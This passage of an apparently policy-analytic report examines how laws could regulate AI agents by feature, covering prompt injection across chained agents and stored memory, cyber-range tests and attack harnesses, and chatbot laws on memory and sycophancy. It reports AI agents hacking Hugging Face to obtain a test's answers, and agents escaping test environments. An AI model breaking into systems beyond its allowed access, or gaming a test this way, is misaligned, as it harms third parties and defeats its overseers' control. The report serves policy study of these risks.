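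Such a test would have to examine the finished product, including its tools and safeguards, because those changed the results so much. It would also need regular updates. In the summer, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had a 2.0% failure rate within 15 tries on the Gray Swan benchmark. The rate was 4.8% in September, after the benchmark added 670 attacks and nine scenarios and its results began to include answers from fallback models. The browser attacks were also dated, because Anthropic developed them against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them on its newer models. An attacker who adapted to the new safeguards might do better.

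### Splitting the combination

A company can avoid a rule on products that combine all three features by selling the parts separately. One firm sells an assistant that reads mail and files, another sells a tool that can send web requests, and the customer connects them. Neither product alone has all three features. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI systems, makes such combinations easy, and Willison warns that vendors cannot protect customers who combine tools themselves.

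A firm can do the same within a single office by using two agents. Suppose the letting agency's first agent reads the inbox and writes a daily summary to a shared folder, but cannot send anything out. Its second agent reads that folder and the tenancy files and emails tenants, but never sees incoming mail. Taken separately, each agent has two of the three features. If an injected instruction survives in the summary, though, the second agent may act on it, and together the two agents have all three.

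To close this gap, the law would have to define untrusted content by its origin. Text from a stranger, and anything an AI system writes after reading it, would remain untrusted until a person had checked it. Meta suggests a similar approach for agents that write internal code, in which the agents would filter every source by who wrote it. The drawback is that an agency's own records are full of text from outsiders, such as repair requests and application forms. Even the agent that sends rent reminders would become a regulated product if staff pasted tenants' messages into a notes field in the ledger.

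Meta's rule applies within a session and assumes that a new session contains no injected instructions. An agent with persistent memory can carry an injected instruction from one session into the next, so the law would have to treat stored memories as untrusted too. Meta allows an agent to make a one-way change of configuration partway through a session. For example, the agent could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

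When customers combine tools, it is more practical to put the duty on the scaffold, the software that connects the tools. Meta proposes labeling each tool with which of the three properties it has. The scaffold could then request approval when a customer's tools together have all three. A law could require commercial scaffolds to do this and connector makers to label their tools honestly. OpenClaw users could still delete the check, but a mail login that cannot send would remove one of the properties whatever software they ran.

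### What the limits cost

An email assistant can keep most of its value even if staff must approve each email. Suppose the letting agency answers 60 emails a day and each takes three minutes to write, or three hours in all (these figures are invented). If staff spend 30 seconds checking each draft, the assistant still saves two and a half hours. Letting it send emails without approval would save only another 30 minutes. The lost value V in the redesign rule is therefore small, so a provider facing a costly licence would probably add an approval button.

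Meta acknowledges that its own rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. The confirmation screen should therefore show what will leave the mailbox and who will receive it, because the agent's description of its work may hide the attack. An approval button for outgoing emails would not have stopped EchoLeak, since the data left without Copilot sending one. Providers would also have to block automatic requests to unknown servers, and users would lose little beyond some images and links.

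Agents that work unattended lose much more. A coding agent that runs overnight cannot wait for approval of each change, and Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit its rule because human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Meta is researching supervision by other AI agents for these uses. An overseer that reads the same email as the agent it supervises could be hijacked by the same text, so a law that accepted AI approval would need to require that the overseer see only the proposed action and no untrusted content.

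## Code execution and network access: cyber tests and the Hugging Face intrusion

A coding agent that works overnight depends on code execution, in which the scaffold runs programs the model writes and returns their output. Once an agent can run programs, a list of its other tools gives little idea of what it can do, because a program can read files, call outside services or send messages if the machine's permissions allow it. One popular scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a command line as its only tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of a standard set of software bugs, while a much more elaborate scaffold solved 77.6%.

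A law triggered by code execution alone would cover almost every coding assistant on sale, most of them harmless. Network access, meaning the other machines that an agent's programs can reach, varies more between products and has more effect on how much damage an agent can do. Most of the evidence on these two features comes from hacking tests, where a tester can check whether the AI system broke in.

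### Separating the model from its surroundings

Two kinds of experiment can help show how much of the risk comes from the model. Researchers can keep the model fixed and change its surroundings, such as the scaffold, the tools or the token limit, or they can keep the surroundings fixed and change the model. The two measured effects may not add up to the total risk, as an example with invented numbers shows.

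Suppose a criminal uses an agent to break into small firms' servers. A weak model gets into 1% of the servers it tries, and a strong one gets into 20%. The agent can try 10 servers a week over a home internet connection, or 500 with rented cloud machines.

| Break-ins per week (invented) | Home connection | Cloud machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.1 | 5 |
| Strong model | 2 | 100 |

The stronger model alone multiplies break-ins by 20, wider access alone multiplies them by 50, and the two together multiply them by 1,000, from 0.1 to 100 a week. That is an increase of 99.9 a week. Changing only the model would have added 1.9, and changing only the access would have added 4.9. The other 93.1 occur only when both change, so they can't be divided between the model and the access. Either kind of limit would still work well if it held. Taking the cloud machines away from the strong model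 would prevent 98% of the break-ins, and replacing the strong model with the weak one would prevent 95%.

Real systems do not always multiply in this way. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports results from HAL, a public agent leaderboard, for two models, each run in both a software engineering scaffold and a general-purpose one. "Medium" is a setting for how long GPT-5 reasons.

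| Tasks solved | Software-engineering scaffold | General scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46% | 12% |

Changing the scaffold lowered each model's score by 34 points, and the gap between the models was 22 points with both scaffolds, so the two effects add in this case.

### The same model with different tools

Other studies that hold the model fixed have found effects of similar size. *Mingbird* (2026) describes an experiment by Starace with five models and three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. More tools do not always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a company that cut its agent's tools from 15 to two and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%. A legal trigger based on the number of tools would have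 classified the less successful version as more dangerous.

The largest recent comparison instead found that scaffolds had little effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds only 0.3%. The scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

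These findings conflict less than they seem to. All three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* let the model run commands, so the study compared different ways of giving roughly the same access. The three models were also similarly strong, which helps explain why the choice of model mattered so little. Better models may also depend less on their scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the standard software faults depending on its scaffold, a spread of 20 points, compared with 0.8 points for Opus 4.5 in the two scaffolds described earlier. On another benchmark, though, Opus 4.5's scores differed by 9.5 points between two scaffolds.

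Hacking tests give a more dramatic result. The consulting firm Booz Allen gave 18 models an attacker's machine and told them to break into a defended company network, issuing one command at a time with no supporting software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to break in from outside without a stolen login and take full control. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th, but it rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen paired it with an attack harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. The firm concluded that risk should be measured by system rather than by model. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it gains from alarm about cheap models, and it did not publish an exact score for the harness run.

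Some arithmetic makes the result more plausible. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an intrusion takes 32 consecutive steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole attack in about 3% of its attempts (0.9^32). If a harness notices each failure and lets the model retry that step once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack succeeds 72% of the time. A better model that got each step right 99% of the time without retries would do equally well.

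A harness like this substitutes for a better model. Network access is different, because an agent with no route to its target can't get there by retrying. This suggests that regulators should count a scaffold's help with reasoning and persistence as part of the model's capability, and treat only the access it supplies as a deployment feature. A law can hardly restrict the harness itself, which is as easy to copy as any other scaffold. But tests of a model's hacking ability need a good harness, or a model that could score 80 may score only 13.

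The number of tokens an agent may use has a similar effect. *Beyond Success Rate* found that security agents solved more offensive puzzles when they had more computation at answer time, and that open-weight models with enough of it could approach the best proprietary ones. Defensive investigation did not improve in the same way, because it depended more on careful use of tools. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) used one 32-billion-parameter open model and varied five things an attacker could change, including the number of attempts and the prompts. With eight hours on a single high-end chip, such changes raised the agent's success on a set of high-school hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to the baseline. A provider that caps tokens per task therefore limits what the system can do, but the cap applies only to customers who rent the model, since anyone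 running an open-weight model sets their own.

A pair of studies by the research organisation RAND shows how easily the two comparisons get mixed up. In the first, people with AI assistance did not do significantly better on hacking puzzles than people without it, and they almost never solved the harder ones. Researchers later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether. Letting the AI act for itself surely helped, but the models had also improved between the two studies, so the results cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

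### Different models on the same network

The clearest test with different models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into by planning an attack and recovering from its mistakes. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

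Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it.

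| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut off GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

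All three models faced the same network with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI does not specify in its summary whether they also had the same scaffold and token budget. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledges GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. That caveat deserves some weight, given how much a harness helped Sonnet 5. Still, a gap between no successes and 23 out of 23 is hard to attribute to prompting alone. A rule based only on features would have put all three systems in the same class, though only two of them could take over the network.

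The test favoured the attackers in several ways. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching and responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without login details. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. AISI therefore cannot tell whether the models would avoid detection on a live network. It still regards the results as a lower bound on the models' abilities, because it did not try to find their upper limit.

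Other tests support the finding that the newer models are much better at hacking. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%).

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. AISI tested for something close to the second criterion, and its results support the rating. OpenAI's threshold is based on ability, but the company responded mostly by limiting access. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity requests and reserved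 a more permissive version for vetted users, whose activity it monitors.

Limits of that kind lose some of their value as other developers catch up. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a lag of about seven months. If these gaps persist, a rule that keeps a dangerous model from attackers gives defenders a useful four to seven months to repair their systems. After that, the harm again depends on what attackers can reach.

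### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI called "even more capable".

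OpenAI first treated the incident as a security failure. It later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. It also found that a research model used only inside the company had driven most of the intrusion, and called this the most severe case it had found among its models.

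Executives at other AI companies demanded more information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise of a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the details and for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Sherman notes that a Chinese open-source model had helped with the defence, so limits on capable models can also hinder the people under attack.

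Besides this break-in, AISI lists incidents in which agents did unsanctioned hacking during cybersecurity evaluations, including in its own testing and at Anthropic and Meta.

### What a limit on access has to withstand

Grades like Singapore's count only the access that a company grants. An agent's effective access also includes any it can take for itself. A modest model in a letting agency's mailbox can take almost none, so a rule on connectors and permissions describes the risk well. A model that can take over a well-built network may be able to take more access than the company granted it.

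Running more tests also raises the chance that a barrier will fail at least once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its test environment in any one run. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. If an improvement to the model made it ten times as likely to escape the same environment, at least one escape over the same number of runs would be nearly certain.

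Whether a limit on access works therefore depends on the model's ability, which is the best argument for keeping a trigger based on the model. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, and the two strongest models still defeated its defenses every time. Few companies can assume that an internal barrier built to the same standard would stop those models, at least if nobody is monitoring the barrier.

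The same evidence also supports a rule on access. However capable the agents were, they could reach Hugging Face only because their machines had some path to the internet. AISI switched off internet access throughout its Zero Energy test. But an isolated agent cannot download software, consult documentation or practise on realistic systems. A laboratory that needs those things has to leave some connections open, and the model may exploit any of them.

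Testers disagree about whether a model will try to get out of its test environment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated cybersecurity evaluations with its filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the same model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both could be right, since AISI's scenarios covered only one kind of work and OpenAI used different tests. But the disagreement makes a model's good behaviour a poor basis for deciding how secure its test environment needs to be.

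A law could combine the two triggers by requiring stronger isolation for models that show more ability in tests. Biological laboratories already work this way, with stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. A model that cannot complete a weakly defended cyber range might need only an ordinary sandbox. One that can take over a hardened network might have to run on machines with no route to the internet, or under a security team that watches every connection and can cut it off. An inspector could check the network's design and the staffing without understanding the model.

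Measuring the ability would be harder, and developers would have a reason to measure it badly. A laboratory that wanted weaker containment could test its model with a poor scaffold or a small token budget and truthfully report a low score. The law would need to specify the budget and the scaffold, possibly more than one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on which models are best, with higher figures meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, which tests agents on the web, so a regulator that used a single scaffold could rank the models wrongly.

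### Models that only their developer uses

The research model behind most of the break-in had no customers. A rule that took effect when a company offered a product with code execution or network access would not have covered it, and neither would a duty to test models before release. Companies could also avoid such rules by keeping a model in-house. In the earlier formula for redesigning a product, a company that does this pays nothing for redesign and loses only the sales. That loss may be small for a model whose main value is speeding up the company's own research.

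Rules based on the developer's size do better here because California's duty to report on risk covers models used in-house. SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that caused no physical harm to anyone might fit none of these definitions.

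Existing computer-crime law is also hard to apply. The main American statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

### The research exemption in the AI Act

In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act applies to laboratory tests at all. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. On the broadest reading, a developer that has not released a model has no obligations under the Act for what happens during testing. The exclusion is clearly meant to let researchers build and study systems without first completing the paperwork required for a product.

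The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check conformity with the law. An agent that escapes into another company's servers does not fit that definition, even though it has reached the real world. Based on that wording, a developer could fairly argue that its test was a simulation that went wrong.

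Other parts of the Act support a wider reading. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if the exclusion removed everything that happens before release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, which also supports duties before release. Under Recital 97, the duties on models should not apply when a developer uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A break-in that exposed personal data would affect people's rights, but a recital only guides interpretation and cannot create a duty by itself.

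The argument is easier to make when the tested model is already on sale. A company that has placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, for example, has continuing duties for that model, including ensuring adequate cybersecurity. If a released and an unreleased model act together, as they did at Hugging Face, the Commission could rely on the released one. It would then be enforcing the Act against the weaker model because the company was selling it.

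The Commission may soon have to decide whether the Act's research exemption covers cyber tests. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It also described some lawyers' argument that the exemption puts such tests outside the Act. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

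Legislators could avoid the dispute by making the duty depend on a model's network access instead of its release. A rule could apply once a company lets a model above a set level of hacking ability run code on a machine with any connection to outside networks, whether for a customer, an employee or a test. Researchers could still study a dangerous model on isolated machines, which preserves most of what the exemption protects. But no customer would see or complain about a model used only internally, so the regulator would depend on the company's own logs, and OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in at Hugging Face.

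## Persistent memory: the companion chatbot laws of New York and California

New York already uses a deployment feature, persistent memory, to help define which AI products it regulates. Its law on "AI companions", in force since 5 November 2025, covers a chatbot only if it keeps information from earlier conversations and meets other conditions. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers many of the same products without mentioning memory. Both laws target chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI. Under both, coverage does not depend on how capable the model is, how much computation went into training it, or how large its developer is.

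### Two definitions

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by:

1. "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions and user preferences", to personalise the conversation and keep it going;
2. asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct reply; and
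3. "sustaining an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user".

The word "and" means that a product must do all three. As a fourth condition, it must be designed to simulate a relationship. An earlier New York State bill also listed retaining information first, but its other elements included asking questions and giving advice, which almost every assistant does.

California's law, as given in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by its function, as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". In *The Rest of the West*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that studies data protection, calls this definition capability-based, because it covers what a chatbot could do. It calls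 New York's behaviour-based, because the chatbot has to behave in the listed ways. Capability in this sense doesn't depend on scores on hard tests, since a small, old model with a name and a backstory could meet a lonely person's social needs as well as a frontier model could.

The duties in the table come from the text of SB 243 and from AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

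| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect it and refer the user to crisis services | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer the user to crisis services |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Anyone it could reasonably mislead; known minors always, with a reminder to take a break every three hours |
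| Other duties | None | Limits on sexual content for known minors; a warning that chatbots may not suit some minors; yearly reports to the state from July 2027 |
| Main exemptions | Customer service; tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help; internal business use | Bots used only for customer service, productivity or similar purposes; some video game characters and voice assistants |
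| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, who can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

These duties are light. An operator has to add notices and a way to respond to crises, but it can leave memory switched on for everyone.

### The deaths behind the laws

A 2024 lawsuit alleged that Character.AI's chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. Several states then began investigating the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). New York enacted its companion chatbot law in May 2025. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, cites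 memory as one reason for concern, noting that these systems may remember personal details, adapt their personality to the user and aim to keep people engaged.

The best-known case since then involved ChatGPT, a general assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI that August. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the family's allegation that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. It also lists the case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in 2023 after months of conversations on Character.AI.

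These lawsuits allege harm that built up over months, which helps explain why legislators defined the product by the relationship it offers. A compute threshold would have missed many small companion apps that run on a rented or open-weight model. The committee also cites a Minnesota report in which about half of teenagers said they used companion chatbots, 11% of them daily.

### Memory and agreement

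If memory makes these products more dangerous, it most likely does so through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that context. Profiles built from a user's past conversations produced the largest increases in overly affirming answers, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models, and 38 people is a small sample. Some models also became more agreeable when given invented context unrelated to the user, so personal information is only part of the cause.

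*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used a memory system with models that received the earlier conversations in full. Across three memory systems and five models, those with a memory system were more sycophantic. The researchers found that much of the increase came from extraction, the step in which software condenses a conversation into notes. One plausible reason is that the notes leave out the user's doubts. Suppose a user writes that she sometimes wonders whether her sister dislikes her, though she is probably just tired. The system might save this as "user's sister dislikes her", and the model would later treat it as fact.

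*PersistBench* (2026) gave models open-ended questions along with stored memories that contained false or extreme views. The questions never asked for an answer from the user's point of view, but models often echoed the views in memory. They also flattered users' self-image and deferred to expertise that users claimed to have.

Evidence that memory makes people more dependent is less direct. In a *Science* study that the California committee cites, Cheng and colleagues found that AI models validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted such models more and wanted to use them again. This study was about sycophancy, and the memory studies measured models' answers without tracking the effects on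 users' lives. Together they make it likely that memory increases dependence, but a much better test would be to randomly switch memory on or off for real users and follow them for months.

Memory also has benefits. It spares a bereaved user from explaining the loss again every evening, and a chatbot that remembers last week's mention of self-harm can respond more carefully today. New York's 2025 law allows both, because it requires only notices and crisis referrals from products with memory.

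### Stored conversations and false memories

Switching off memory does not delete what a company has already stored. Character.AI's owner went into bankruptcy in 2026, and on 14 October 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the business. Character.AI's records include private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The attorneys general also worried that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors that Character.AI had adopted voluntarily. Neither New York's 2025 law nor SB 243 limits how long an operator may keep conversations.

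An attacker can also use prompt injection to make an assistant save a false note about its user, which then affects later sessions. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for a related weakness that requires no hacking. It asks models questions based on plausible but invented memories and checks whether they confirm these memories as real. If a model does, anyone holding the user's phone can convince it of events that never happened.

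### Getting out of each definition

The table applies the two 2025 definitions to five invented products.

| Product | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app that remembers users and asks how they feel | Covered | Covered |
| The same app, if it discusses feelings only when the user raises them | Not covered | Covered |
| The same app, if it forgets everything after each session | Probably not covered | Unclear |
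| General assistant with memory that a student confides in every night | Unclear | Probably covered |
| Running coach that remembers injuries and asks how the user is feeling | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |

A provider can escape New York's law by dropping any one element of its definition, and it would keep memory and drop something else. Suppose complying costs a small companion app $150,000 a year (all figures are invented). Removing memory would cost it $1 million in cancelled subscriptions. Removing the unprompted questions would be the cheapest option, at $20,000 in engineering and $60,000 in lost subscriptions. The app would still remember its users and discuss their troubles every night, but New York would no longer require it to respond to talk of suicide.

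This calculation changes once other states have similar laws. If the app also operates in California, it needs a crisis protocol there anyway, and complying in New York might cost only another $10,000 for the notices. Falling outside New York's definition alone would no longer save money. A weak definition in one state therefore does less harm when a stricter state requires nearly the same thing.

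California's definition is harder to escape than New York's because it does not list features that a provider can remove. Even an app without persistent memory may be covered, since it presents the same character with the same voice every evening and the user remembers the relationship. A court would have to decide whether "being able to sustain a relationship" requires the chatbot to recall something. Providers may therefore need a lawyer's opinion on whether California's law covers their product, whereas they can check it against New York's list themselves.

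General assistants are the hardest case. The law firm Crowell & Moring discussed the risk to them in *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*. California's exemption does not help them much, because an assistant that answers questions on any subject can hardly show that people use it "only" for productivity. The California committee takes the same view, noting that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots because they use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic.

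New York's exemption depends instead on what a company mainly designs and markets its product for. OpenAI could present ChatGPT as a tool for work and research, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it can "act like a friend". ChatGPT, which appears most often in the recent lawsuits, therefore has the least certain status under New York's 2025 law.

The running coach shows the opposite error. It remembers personal details, asks about feelings and talks about the user's life, so it could meet New York's three elements if a court decided that a coaching relationship counts. FPF warns that California's definition may also cover tutoring and coaching tools whose main purpose is not companionship. Complying with these unintended duties would at least cost the companies little.

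### Memory as the thing restricted

Both states passed new laws in 2026, and both now restrict memory for minors instead of using it to identify which products are covered. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers nearly any chatbot, because it applies to generative AI with a natural-language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes how little time this leaves companies. The law prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. One is using information about a child's health, or other personal matters, that the child shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The 12-hour limit stops an operator from keeping one session open for weeks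 and treating everything in it as current.

An operator must switch these features off for any user it has not verified is an adult. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. The productivity exemption now applies only if the chatbot cannot answer questions on other topics, so general assistants do not qualify. The 2025 law remains in force alongside the new one.

SB 1119, California's successor to SB 243, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September, and *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The bill's text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and defines "persistent conversational memory" as the use of earlier conversations in later ones. From 1 July 2027, operators must disable such memory by default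 for children, and only a parent can turn it on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law appears to allow memory by default if the operator has effective safeguards. By default, the law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day.

The two memory rules differ most when a child is in danger. California's definition excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's prohibition has no such exception, so if a teenager mentions self-harm on Monday, the chatbot apparently may not use that information on Tuesday. The crisis protocol would still apply if the teenager raised the subject again. New York also has no provision for parental consent.

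An earlier version of SB 1119 would have put children's accounts in an "ephemeral mode" that deleted their conversations within 48 hours. The enacted version restricts selling and sharing children's data but has no such deletion rule, and it requires operators to keep records of serious self-harm conversations for at least three years. Its definition depends on function, and its default settings depend on age. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt from independent audits until 2032. SB 53 uses the same revenue figure to separate large frontier developers from others.

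Unless the legislature intervenes, SB 1119 may leave minors in California with fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they have now. The bill deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the reminders every three hours. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after signing, but the replacement duties begin six months later.

When a law applies broadly, the problem of definition shifts to the duties it imposes. New York's 2026 law bans outputs suggesting that a chatbot is a human character, real or fictional. A history app in which pupils question a simulated Abraham Lincoln would apparently break that rule, and the exemptions for research and customer service do not clearly cover it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would effectively ban minors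 from increasingly essential tools. Justine Gluck, an FPF analyst, was more measured, asking in Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

New York's 2026 law has an important advantage over the 2025 law, which covers only products that have every listed feature. Removing one of those features exempts a product from the 2025 law. Under the 2026 law, removing one unsafe feature makes the product safer, but the other 11 prohibitions still apply. The easiest way to avoid the 2026 law is to exclude minors, as Character.AI did before the law existed, though this works only as well as the age check.

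### Copies in other states

By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). Most used some version of New York's or California's original definition. Oregon followed New York in listing behaviours, including retaining information across sessions, while Washington followed California more closely. The Oregon and Washington laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

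Oregon and Washington changed the duties more than the definitions. Oregon bars chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, while Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and restricts excessive praise. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that it is still unclear whether either law covers customer-service bots that remember users and personalise their replies. China's internet regulator also used a definition based on function in the rules it proposed in December 2025, which cover services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users.

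### Enforcement so far

New York began with an open letter in November 2025, in which Hochul reminded AI companies that the law was in force, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). The largest state action since then is a lawsuit that the attorneys general of eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes. The suit does not use a companion chatbot law. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

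Three of the eight states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, had passed chatbot laws by June, but all eight sued under consumer protection law, which does not require them to prove that ChatGPT is a companion or that it remembers users. They will have to convince a court that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, which is slower and less predictable than checking whether a notice appeared every three hours, but OpenAI cannot escape the claims by removing a feature from ChatGPT.

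## Payment access: the AI AGENT Act and existing payment law

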